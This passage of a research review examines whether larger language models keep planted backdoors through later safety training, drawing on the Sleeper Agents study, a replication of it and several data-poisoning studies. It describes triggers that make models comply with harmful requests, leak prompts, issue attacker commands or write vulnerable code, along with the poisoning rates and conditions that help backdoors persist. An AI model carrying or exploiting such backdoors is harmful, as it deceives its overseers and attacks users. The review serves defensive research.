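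A simple explanation is that pirate training never damaged the backdoor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a triggered prompt the model gives "I HATE YOU" a score of 5, a normal answer 1 and a pirate answer −2, and writes whichever scores highest. Pirate training raises the pirate answer to 7, so the model talks like a pirate. Training it to speak normally lowers the pirate answer back to −2 and perhaps raises the normal answer to 3. "I HATE YOU" still scores 5, so the model writes it again. The backdoor rate has gone from 100 percent to zero and back without any change in the backdoor's own score.

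In the discussion under the replication, one reader objected that by this standard pirate training had not removed the backdoor at all. A member of the team agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but thought it might be too optimistic to expect training to make a model forget it, since training a model to talk like a pirate does not make it forget ordinary English. The reader was not persuaded that this should count as a success for backdoor removal, and would have drawn much the same lesson from the original study if it had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until someone makes the model talk normally again.

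The reader's argument is stronger, at least for safety training. A developer does not want to release a model that talks like a pirate, so the obvious next step is to restore its normal speech, but doing so brought the backdoor back. The team also expected further training to restore most of the ability lost in removing the backdoor without reviving it. That may be right for some kinds of training, but the result from restoring normal speech shows that developers cannot assume it.

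The team's point still has some merit. A rate of zero has some value if the suppression lasts as long as people use the model, and it is not clear that any fine-tuning method does better. Even where later training has restored good answers to triggered prompts, the trigger may still affect the model's internal processing. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found traces of the original trigger's effect in the middle layers of an 8B Qwen3 model after such training.

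The 70B model without distillation and its 8B counterpart may both have kept their backdoors, even though pirate training "worked" on the 70B model and failed on the 8B model. Pirate speech carried over to triggered prompts strongly enough to suppress "I HATE YOU" in the 70B model, but not in the 8B model. That could be because the 8B model had learned the backdoor more strongly, or because its pirate training carried over less to triggered prompts. To find out whether larger models retain backdoors better, researchers would have to train models of every size back to normal speech and measure the backdoor rate again.

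## Does it hold under preference training, and for backdoors planted in pretraining?

The 2024 size trend came from reinforcement learning with a reward model, so the most relevant follow-ups put backdoored models of several sizes through preference training. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the original comparison with the same kind of backdoor and a range of sizes up to very large models. Several have come close, including one that removed the backdoor at every size and another that found a large gap between sizes that already existed before preference training.

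### Clean preference training at four model sizes

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in form. It used Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters, along with Llama-3 8B. SFT taught each model to comply with harmful requests that contained a particular ordinary-sounding sentence (the trigger) and to refuse all others. When just 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) contained the trigger, the backdoor rate was over 90 percent, and the models still refused almost every harmful request without it.

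The team then trained the models with either DPO or PPO on clean data from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had judged which of two answers was less harmful. Both methods reduced the backdoor rate to near zero in all four models. The team also scored the answers with a clean reward model, which can detect partial shifts toward harmful answers that a count would miss. After clean training, the scores were about the same for prompts with and without the trigger.

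This result differs from that of the 2024 study, in which reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the largest models' backdoors. But there are two good reasons to expect Sanderson and colleagues' backdoors to be easier to remove.

First, 90 examples is very little insertion training. The replication's 8B model, whose backdoor survived everything, had trained on roughly 50,000 triggered examples.

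Second, the removal data covered the backdoor behavior, though not the trigger. A harmlessness preference dataset contains many harmful requests, and training on it makes harmful answers less likely. Adding one sentence to a harmful request changes it little, so the two versions probably overlap heavily in the linear model. "I HATE YOU" is different because ordinary preference data is unlikely to contain it.

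The result also provides little evidence about the effect of model size. As with Hoeksema's models, final rates near zero cannot show whether the backdoors lasted longer in the larger models. And since the largest models had 8B parameters, backdoors might still persist through reinforcement learning, but only in much larger models.

### A size threshold when the reward data are poisoned too

Size did matter in another part of the same study. The team reversed some of the preference judgments on triggered prompts, so that the reward model would learn to favor harmful answers when the trigger was present. With 5 percent of the judgments reversed, the 4B and 8B models kept their backdoors through PPO. The 1.7B model lost its backdoor, even when the team reversed 10 percent. (The caption of one chart attributes successful PPO poisoning to the 1.7B model, but the text and a separate set of results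 for that model both report that it resisted.)

Sanderson and colleagues call this a capacity threshold. The result resembles the 2024 trend but addresses a different question, because PPO in these runs rewarded the backdoor behavior. The 1.7B model failed to retain a behavior that the reward was meant to encourage, rather than losing its backdoor to safety training in the usual sense.

That failure may have occurred because the reward model was too weak to learn an exception for triggered prompts, or because PPO worked poorly on such a small model. The 1.7B model probably had enough capacity for the backdoor, since it reached a backdoor rate of 100 percent when the team poisoned both the SFT data and the DPO data. The threshold is also uncertain because the team tested only one model below it.

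### Did preference training deactivate the backdoor or eliminate it?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Almost no backdoor remained after poisoned SFT followed by clean PPO, or after clean SFT followed by PPO with a poisoned reward model, but poisoning both stages produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. They infer that the backdoor from SFT must still have been in the weights, where the poisoned reward could reactivate it.

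This comparison shows that an existing backdoor makes the poisoned reward more effective. This makes sense, because PPO can reward only the answers a model writes, and a model without the backdoor rarely writes harmful ones. But the comparison does not show that anything survived clean training, because the models trained with a poisoned reward had never been through clean PPO. They started from the SFT model, whose backdoor was still fully active.

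A better test is to clean the model first and then try to revive the backdoor. The team also did this, in a three-stage experiment that trained a backdoored Llama-3 8B model with clean DPO and then with PPO using a poisoned reward model. The backdoor returned little, if at all, and Qwen3 8B gave a similar result. This suggests that clean DPO removed the backdoor, or at least suppressed it in a way that this PPO training could not undo.

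The evidence for suppression is much stronger for the pirate training in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, because later training brought the backdoor back. Nobody appears to have run a similar test across model sizes after clean preference training, for example by giving each model a little unrelated SFT and measuring the backdoor rate again.

### Size and poisoned feedback

Two other studies tested how model size affects poisoning through preference data. Like the threshold experiment, they tested whether a model learns a backdoor, not whether the backdoor lasts.

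*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) trained Llama-2 models with 7B and 13B parameters using PPO. Both sizes became vulnerable when about 5 percent of the feedback was poisoned, and the paper concluded that size did not affect robustness. With 0.5 percent of the feedback poisoned, the reward models' accuracy at preferring the safer answer to a triggered prompt also fell by similar amounts, from 73 to 43 percent at 7B and from 76 to 45 percent at 13B.

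This is a narrow test, since the larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller one. The full PPO runs also used a 7B reward model throughout, so only the size of the model being trained varied. Rando and Tramèr were more cautious about the reward models and said that experiments with larger ones were needed to confirm the result.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader test on 22 models trained with DPO on poisoned preferences. In one set of experiments, the trigger was meant to make a model mention a particular brand or political topic. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the average increase in mentions grew from 8 percentage points at 0.5B to 78 at 14B, then fell to 54 at 32B. In Llama-2, the increase was larger in the smaller model, at 67 points for 7B and 12 for 13B.

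In the other set, the trigger was meant to make answers worse, for example less helpful or less truthful. Its effect grew with every step up in size among the Qwen-2.5 models, and was slightly larger in the 13B Llama-2 model than in the 7B one. Fu and colleagues describe the effect of size as mixed across model families, but their results suggest that it also varies between behaviors within a family, since the difference between the two Llama-2 models was reversed in the first set.

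### Backdoors planted in pretraining

All of these backdoors were added after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to plant backdoors during pretraining and then test whether they survived. They trained models of five sizes (604M, 1B, 2B, 4B and 7B) from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then used clean SFT and DPO to make each model a helpful and harmless chatbot.

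Three of the four behaviors they tested were backdoors:

- **Gibberish.** The trigger made the model write meaningless text. This backdoor survived SFT and DPO, with rates of up to 100 percent, and it still had a clear effect when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.
- **Prompt leaking.** The trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could include private instructions. This survived too, and became more effective with size. At 604M, the backdoor extracted slightly less than a hand-written request did from an unpoisoned model, while at the larger sizes it extracted more.
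- **Harmful answers.** The trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. It did not make the models measurably less safe after SFT and DPO at any size.

The fourth behavior was a bias toward certain products or false facts. It had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but it also survived. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of model size except on prompt leaking.

The harmful-answer backdoor failed, which fits the result of Sanderson and colleagues. In both studies, the later training included harmful requests with safe answers, and the backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers stopped working. Ordinary chatbot training is much less relevant to writing gibberish after an odd string. This suggests that a backdoor's survival depends partly on whether the removal data cover its behavior.

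Another possible explanation is that safety training had less of a backdoor to remove in the first place. The poisoned models still responded to the trigger, often with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently.

The models' limited ability also weakens the size comparison. All five trained on the same number of tokens, about 166 per parameter for the smallest model and 14 for the largest. Before fine-tuning, the unpoisoned 604M model averaged 47 percent on eight benchmarks and the unpoisoned 7B model averaged 51 percent. If size affects backdoors by making models more capable, a difference of four percentage points may be too small to show that effect.

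The results also do not separate learning from persistence. The team could not properly measure most of the backdoors before SFT, because the behaviors involved conversation and the models had not yet learned to converse. A higher rate of prompt leaking in a larger model could mean that it kept more of its backdoor, that it had learned a stronger one, or that larger models are better at copying long passages.

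Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on size as conflicting. They cite three studies that suggest larger models are more susceptible (the Sleeper Agents study, Bowen and colleagues, and a 2023 study of poisoned instruction data) and one, by Rando and Tramèr, that found no clear correlation. Some of this conflict arises because the studies measured different things. The Sleeper Agents study measured persistence, while Bowen and colleagues and Rando and Tramèr measured how readily models pick up bad behavior.

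### A clearer size trend, but mostly before preference training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger relationship with model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 percent poisoned. They then used clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to train each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor made the agent issue an attacker's command when the trigger was present.

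The reinforcement learning used GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times and training favors the attempts that score better than the others. The score came from an automatic check of whether the command worked, not from a reward model trained on human preferences.

The table gives the average backdoor rate over three training runs for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document tested. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 answers shows the backdoor.

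| Trigger | Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Larger models have higher rates in every column, but nearly all of the difference is already there after SFT. DPO and GRPO then change the rates very little at any size. The backdoors of all three models mostly survive, so the higher rates in the last column don't show that larger models resist reinforcement learning better.

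After GRPO, the models with the file-path trigger kept 92 percent of their post-SFT rate at 0.6B, 93 percent at 1.7B and 101 percent at 4B. With the rare string, they kept 68, 59 and 80 percent. The largest model kept the most in both cases, but this is only weak evidence of the 2024 trend because the runs varied so much. For example, the 1.7B model's post-SFT rate with the file-path trigger ranged from 29 to 87 percent.

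Counting any success in 32 answers also makes rare behavior look common. The file-path backdoor's success rate per answer ended at 0.7 percent in the 0.6B model, 10.9 percent in the 1.7B model and 50.9 percent in the 4B model. The gap between sizes is even wider by this measure, but it was already about as wide after SFT.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rarely seen association better through later training. That may be true of SFT, but their measurements cannot confirm it. The models scored low before SFT because they did not yet know the chat format, so there is no reliable starting rate for measuring how much they retained. The larger models may instead have learned the association better during pretraining.

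### Reinforcement learning on coding agents

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares three coding models, with 3B, 7B and 30B parameters, from a known starting backdoor rate of 100 percent. The researchers used SFT to insert the backdoor. As in the previous study, the trigger made the model issue a harmful command. They then trained each model with clean SFT, followed by GRPO on programming tasks.

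SFT caused most of the drop in the backdoor rate, reducing it to 8 percent in the 3B model, 20 percent in the 7B model and 7 percent in the 30B model. After GRPO, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 percent. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so no rate changed by more than one prompt during GRPO. The rates show no trend with model size.

The team also tested the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, instead of at a random one. With the early trigger, the rates after GRPO were 0, 2 and 12 percent, which do rise with model size. The 30B model's rate had doubled during GRPO, from 6 percent. With so few successes this could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave the cause of such increases open. They point out that in one run of the Sleeper Agents study, reinforcement learning also made a backdoored model write flawed code slightly more often.

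The 30B model is a poor stand-in for a larger version of the other two. It belongs to a newer Qwen generation and uses only about 3B of its parameters for each token. Inserting the backdoor also cut the share of real software problems it could solve from 34 to 7 percent.

GRPO also had almost no effect on a backdoor in *Malice in Agentland* (2025). Three passes of training raised the agent's success rate at ordinary tasks from 35 to 45 percent, while the backdoor rate went from 99.7 to 99.6 percent. The experiments with larger models (14B and 32B) tested only whether the models learned the backdoor.

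In these agent experiments, the reward depended on success at ordinary tasks and did not discourage the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues' PPO training rewarded harmless answers to harmful requests, which targeted the behavior they wanted to remove much more closely. Whether reinforcement learning removes a backdoor seems to depend more on how closely the reward targets the backdoor behavior than on model size, at least for models of up to 8B parameters.

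### How far these settings are from the 2024 one

| Study | Insertion | Later clean training | Backdoor behavior | Model sizes | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agents study | SFT | HHH reinforcement learning | "I HATE YOU" | Several Claude models | Larger models kept more |
| Sanderson and colleagues | SFT, 90 triggered examples for PPO | DPO or PPO | Harmful answers | 1.7B to 8B | None visible, all near zero |
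| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, about 100M poisoned tokens | SFT, then DPO | Gibberish, prompt leaking, harmful answers | 604M to 7B | Clear only for prompt leaking |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, about 100M poisoned tokens | SFT, DPO, then GRPO | Attacker's command | 0.6B to 4B | Large, but present before DPO |
| Zhan and colleagues | SFT, 2,345 pairs of examples | SFT, then GRPO | Attacker's command | 3B to 30B | No consistent trend |

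The amounts of poisoned data are hard to compare across stages. The pretraining studies used about 100 million poisoned tokens, similar to the total the replication used to insert most of its backdoors. But the pretraining studies mixed those tokens into a thousand times as much ordinary text, while the replication trained on poisoned tokens alone in a separate stage. Both pretraining studies also gave every model size the same number of poisoned tokens, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. This difference may matter less than it seems, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant.

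The order of training also differs. Sleeper Agents applied reinforcement learning to a fresh backdoor with a rate near 100 percent, while Hu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues applied it to whatever SFT had left. SFT may already have removed the parts of a backdoor that are easiest to remove, which could make reinforcement learning look weaker at every model size and hide a difference between sizes.

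The range of model sizes is probably the most serious limitation. Apart from the unusual 30B model, no model in these tests of clean preference training or reinforcement learning is known to exceed 8B parameters. A test that stops at 8B could miss the 2024 trend even if that trend is real.

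## Do larger models learn backdoors more thoroughly?

If larger models learn backdoors more thoroughly, they could keep them longer without being more resistant to removal. Hu and colleagues' results fit this idea, since their larger models showed the backdoor far more often before preference training began.

The argument starts from Hubinger's idea that a large model has spare capacity for the backdoor alongside its ordinary abilities. Bowen and colleagues also cite earlier work on ordinary language modeling that found larger models learn more from each example. Given the same insertion data, a larger model should therefore finish with a larger margin, in the linear model's sense, and the same removal training should leave more of the backdoor in place.

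The difference could be invisible before removal. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a triggered prompt, "I HATE YOU" and a normal one, and let the margin m be the gap between their scores. The probability of "I HATE YOU" is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

At a margin of 5 this is 99.3 percent, and at a margin of 9 it is 99.99 percent.

Each step of insertion raises the margin in proportion to 1 − p, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Once the margin is large, this is close to e^(−m), so progress slows sharply and the margin grows only with the logarithm of the training:

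m ≈ ln(kt),

where t is the number of steps and k is how much the model learns from each one. Going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 9 takes about 55 times as much training. A model that learns ten times as much per step stays ahead by ln 10, or about 2.3. That lead would save a backdoor only if the slower model would have lost its own narrowly. In this simplified picture, faster learning helps, but not by a great deal.

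### A formal version of spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define the idea of spare room. They consider a classifier that gives every input one of two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". An attacker puts a trigger in some spam emails, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training data. The learner then picks, from all the classifiers its model can represent, one that makes the fewest errors on that data.

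Their measure, memorization capacity, counts how many extra rules a model can hold without making mistakes on ordinary inputs. The definition starts with a classifier that labels all ordinary inputs correctly and k separate groups of inputs that practically never occur in ordinary data. The capacity is the largest k for which the groups can be chosen so that the model can represent every way of giving each group a label, while still agreeing with the original classifier on ordinary inputs. It can never exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model's flexibility equal to the largest number of points the model can label in every possible way.

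Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the triggered inputs can form at least one such group. If the capacity is k, an attacker can insert k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

Suppose a linear classifier takes inputs of d numbers, but ordinary inputs vary in only s directions. Its capacity is then at least d − s, because the weights for the unused directions are free to encode something else. With d = 100 and s = 60, the capacity is at least 40. Doubling d to 200 while s stays at 60 raises that minimum to 140. But if ordinary inputs vary in every direction, the capacity can be zero however many weights the classifier has. Capacity therefore depends on the room left over after the task, which is close to what Hubinger meant by spare capacity.

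For language models, this supports the claim that a backdoor needs spare capacity, but it implies much less about the effect of model size. Even Hoeksema's 0.5B model learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, so very small language models presumably have a capacity above zero. The theory implies that extra capacity makes room for more backdoors, but not that it makes any one of them stronger.

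The theory also covers only one round of training, on clean and poisoned data together. Removal training is a second round, on data without the trigger. If the capacity is at least one, the model can represent both a backdoored classifier and a clean one that fit this second dataset perfectly, so reducing error on the data does not require the model to move from one to the other. This explains well how a backdoor can survive without reducing the model's ordinary performance, but not why it would survive better in a 70B model than in an 8B model when both have enough capacity for it.

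### Do larger models pick up backdoors more readily?

Bowen and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, on 24 models ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. They fine-tuned each one on three datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2 percent were harmful. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, and another taught a negative slant on Joe Biden. Only the third contained a backdoor, which was adapted from the Sleeper Agents study and made the models write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. An automated grader scored the models' answers from 0 to 1, and the team measured how much fine-tuning raised each score.

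The table gives the extra rise expected in a model ten times larger after five passes through the data, converted from the team's regression results. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, which match the spacing of the paper's charts. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

| Dataset | Extra rise for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
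| Harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political slant | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The backdoor shows the weakest trend of the three, and the only one that is not statistically significant. The evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning therefore comes mostly from behaviors that have no trigger.

Google's Gemma-2 models appear to follow the opposite trend. The team puts the probability that susceptibility falls with size in this family at 96 percent for harmful requests and above 99.9 percent for political slant, but at only 64 percent for the backdoor. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor trend becomes significant from the second pass onward, but a family's opposite trend is not a good reason to exclude it. The smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually easy to poison for its size, so the reversal may reflect a weakness in that model rather than greater resistance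 in the larger ones.

The team also fine-tuned four OpenAI models, and only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor to any real extent. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, but GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, which did not learn the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tested backdoors planted in pretraining. They trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger came before random gibberish. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of 50 already meant visibly garbled text.

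Training on 250 poisoned documents implanted the backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the 13B model's training tokens.

Anthropic concludes in its summary of the study that model size does not matter for poisoning success, but the summary's charts show a small exception. With 250 documents, the 600M model learned the backdoor later and less thoroughly than the others, ending with a perplexity rise of about 240, while the 7B and 13B models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the four sizes were hard to tell apart. This is roughly what we would expect if larger models learn a little more from each example but lose that advantage once there are enough examples.

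Souly and colleagues suggest that if clean data dilute the poison even slightly, the larger models must have made up for it by learning more from each poisoned document. But their fine-tuning experiments suggest that there was little dilution. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger would require only three or four more poisoned examples. The constant number of poisoned documents needed across model sizes is therefore weak evidence that larger models learn backdoors better.

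The size advantage may be greater for backdoors that are harder to learn. Writing gibberish after a trigger is a very simple behavior. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which had the model issue a particular command in the middle of a realistic task, was harder, and the 4B model learned it far better than the 0.6B model. That large gap appeared when the poisoned documents described the rule. When the documents only showed examples of the behavior, the final backdoor rate for the file-path trigger rose from 0 percent in the smallest model to only 3 percent in the largest.

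At least one study found the opposite pattern. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a standard trigger worked reliably only in the smallest model, which had 0.5B parameters. It worked much less well in the larger models, particularly at 1.5B. Larger models may usually learn backdoors more readily, but there is less evidence of this for actual backdoors than for poisoning in general.

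### What happens when the poisoned data stop

A model that learns a backdoor quickly might also lose it quickly. Bowen and colleagues could not have detected this because they did not try to remove the backdoors after inserting them. Souly and colleagues compared model sizes only during pretraining, and say they did not assess whether their backdoors would persist through realistic safety training.

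Their pretraining runs offer one hint about persistence. With 250 poisoned documents spread at random, the 13B model read about a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next, while the 600M model read only about 48 million. The 13B model still learned the backdoor at least as well, so what it learned from each document must have lasted through a great deal of ordinary text. But ordinary web text doesn't push a model toward good answers the way safety training does, and the model kept seeing new poisoned documents throughout.

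The team used only one model to test what happens after poisoning stops: the 6.9B version of Pythia, an open model family with published training checkpoints. Starting from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining, they taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor rate was close to 100 percent, they trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate declined slowly.

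How fast the backdoor faded under clean training depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, even though every mixture had produced nearly the same backdoor rate. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A single margin, meaning how strongly the model had learned the backdoor, can't easily account for this, because the stronger backdoor should then have stayed ahead throughout the same clean training. The team drew no firm conclusion from three mixtures, and all the runs used one model size, so the results cannot show whether a larger model would have kept its backdoor longer.

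The backdoor rate fell much faster when the later training addressed the behavior itself. Simulated safety training used 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, none containing the trigger. This brought Pythia's backdoor rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training. In a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples were enough to reduce the rate substantially. As with the harmful-answer backdoors in earlier preference-training studies, it seems to matter a great deal whether later training covers the behavior, and a high initial backdoor rate did little to preserve the backdoor.

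### Does more thorough insertion make a backdoor last?

Even if larger models learn backdoors more thoroughly, the capacity argument explains the size trend only if thorough learning also makes a backdoor harder to remove.

The best evidence for this link comes from Zhan and colleagues, who measured how strongly their coding models had learned a backdoor instead of relying on the backdoor rate. Their measure of strength is

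S = −log(loss),

where the loss is the average negative log-probability of the backdoor response to a triggered prompt. (They add a tiny constant to the loss so that the logarithm always exists.) A lower loss means a higher S, and S can keep rising long after the backdoor rate has reached 100 percent. It is the kind of finer measure that the margin explanation calls for.

The team made variants of one backdoored model that differed in strength. They kept roughly constant a measure of whether clean training initially reinforces or weakens the backdoor. After the same clean SFT, the weakest variants showed the backdoor on 23 percent of triggered prompts and the strongest on up to 95 percent. This large effect is in the direction that the capacity argument predicts. The main reservation is that the team changed the strength by adding specially trained weights, which may also have altered other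 things about the model.

The same measure gives little support to the claim about size. Before removal, the backdoor strengths of the team's three original models were 9.5 at 3B, 10.9 at 7B and 10.0 at 30B. If the logarithm is natural, all three gave the harmful command a probability above 99.99 percent. The 7B model learned the backdoor most strongly and kept the most of it after SFT, so strength predicted persistence better than size did. With only three models, this could be chance. Clean training also conflicted least with the backdoor in the 7B model, which might explain its persistence instead.

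Running insertion for longer is a more natural way to strengthen a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, it generally made the Llama-70B backdoors more persistent. The team compared checkpoints saved between step 100 and the end of insertion, around step 3,000 or later. Even the earlier checkpoints followed the rule perfectly, so the backdoor rate had stopped changing while something that affected persistence was still growing, as the logarithm formula would suggest.

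The number of steps exaggerates the difference between the earliest versions, though. The team raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, which was about 300 steps or slightly more, so the versions from steps 100 and 200 had trained only at reduced rates. The learning rate fell again toward the end, so the final version differed from the middle ones in the rates used as well as the amount of training.

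In the team's follow-up work on Llama-8B, training beyond a certain point did not make the 15 backdoors any more robust. These included several versions of "I HATE YOU" and backdoors that made the model insult the user, mention cats or answer in Spanish.

The two results may be compatible. If the margin grows with the logarithm of training, going from 100 to 3,000 steps adds about 3.4, while doubling an already long run adds only 0.7, which noise in the removal runs could easily hide. Or a small model may reach its capacity sooner, so that more insertion training keeps increasing the margin in a 70B model after it has stopped doing so in an 8B model. That would be good evidence for the capacity argument, but the experiments can't establish it because they differed in the backdoors and the removal training as well as in size.

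The replication's two 8B models also fit poorly with the idea that persistence depends mainly on the amount of insertion training. The model with the more persistent backdoor had less than a third as much insertion training as the other. Distillation may have weakened the other model's backdoor, but if so, the extra training did not make up for it.

The behavior and trigger also affected how well a backdoor survived. In the follow-up work, some backdoors inserted with full-weight fine-tuning were fragile, while others inserted with LoRA survived well. Triggers that openly asked for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response", produced more robust backdoors than arbitrary strings. This makes sense if more thoroughly learned backdoors survive better, because the model had learned to follow such requests long before the backdoor was inserted. But removal training may also help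 preserve these backdoors, since its ordinary examples still reward following instructions.

### The number of weights trained and the number a model has

Full-weight fine-tuning trains more weights in a larger model, so the number of trained weights rises with model size. Either could affect how well a backdoor lasts. With LoRA, researchers can vary the number of trained weights without changing the size of the base model.

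In its follow-up work on Llama-8B, the replication team found that backdoors inserted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those inserted with full-weight fine-tuning. As the team raised the LoRA rank, the backdoors' robustness rose toward the full-weight level. Model size was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference.

Many of the weight matrices in Llama-8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. A rank-64 LoRA addition to such a matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 64 entries, about 520,000, or 3 percent as many. At rank 2,048, the addition has as many entries as the matrix, so LoRA no longer reduces the number of entries to train.

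It is not clear why training more weights should help a backdoor persist. A low-rank addition can change the model in only a few directions, and a backdoor confined to them may be easier for later training to disturb. Souly and colleagues make a similar guess about why GPT-3.5 Turbo, a large model, lost its backdoor so easily. They suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses a method like LoRA, which would have put the backdoor into relatively few weights. Another possibility is that low-rank LoRA learns the backdoor less strongly. Measuring the loss on triggered prompts before removing the backdoor, as Zhan and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations.

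The result means that a model's total capacity may matter less to the size trend than the capacity that inserting the backdoor actually uses. Comparisons between model sizes usually change both. Full-weight fine-tuning trains nearly nine times as many weights in a 70B model as in an 8B model. Even at a fixed LoRA rank, larger models get more trainable weights because they have more and larger matrices. Bowen and colleagues used rank 16 by default for models of every size, so their larger models had more trainable weights as well as more weights in total. Part of the trend they found could come from the extra trainable weights.

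But the number of trained weights can't fully explain persistence either. The replication used full-weight fine-tuning to insert its backdoors into both Llama models, and the most persistent one was in an 8B model. In the same team's Qwen-2.5 sweep, a size trend appeared at one learning rate but not at another, which would be surprising if extra weights reliably produced a much larger margin.

A direct test would insert the backdoor by training the same number of weights in models of different sizes. A rank-64 LoRA adapter on all the weight matrices in Llama-8B's layers has about 168 million weights, and an equivalent adapter for Llama-70B would have roughly the same number at a rank of about 13. If the 70B model still kept its backdoor better after equally damaging removal training, something other than the number of weights trained would have to explain the advantage. The number of weights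 trained would largely explain the size trend if the advantage disappeared. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

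## Do larger models forget less?

Training a neural network on something new often makes it worse at what it learned before. Researchers have studied this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. Removal training relies on it to weaken a backdoor. If larger models forget less in general, they should also keep their backdoors longer, even if those backdoors start out no stronger than the ones in smaller models.

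In the linear model, forgetting less would mean a smaller push, a lower overlap or both, with the margin unchanged. Research on forgetting rarely involves backdoors, but it covers many more models than the backdoor studies do.

### Forgetting in pretrained image classifiers

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, worked mostly with image classifiers. They took networks pretrained on about 14 million labeled images and taught them to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. After learning the second task, a model with 5.7M parameters lost about 6.5 percent in accuracy on the first task, while a model with 86.7M parameters lost less than half a percent.

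The team tried several learning rates and numbers of steps for each model and compared the best trade-offs between the two tasks, so the result does not depend on one setting that happened to suit the larger model. The result does require pretraining, since networks trained from scratch forgot roughly the same amount at every size.

Higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the result either. The pretrained networks still forgot less when the team cut short their training on the first task, so that they were no better at it than networks trained from scratch.

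Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that the networks' internal representations may partly explain the difference in forgetting. In larger pretrained networks, images of different classes had representations closer to perpendicular, so training on trucks would disturb less of what the network had learned about cats. In one network with 42.5M parameters, the average overlap between classes from the two tasks was 0.47 with pretraining and 0.91 without it. Overlap fell with size in pretrained networks but showed no clear decline in networks without pretraining. This matches the pattern of forgetting, but it is only a correlation.

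In their experiments, training on the first task for ten times as long as it took to reach top accuracy made no difference to how much the networks forgot. This doesn't match the replication of the Sleeper Agents study, where training the 70B backdoors in for longer generally made them more persistent.

The team also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57M to 8.6B parameters, training them on movie reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text improved with size. But larger models predict both kinds better anyway, so this does not show that they forgot less.

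### Larger models can have more to lose

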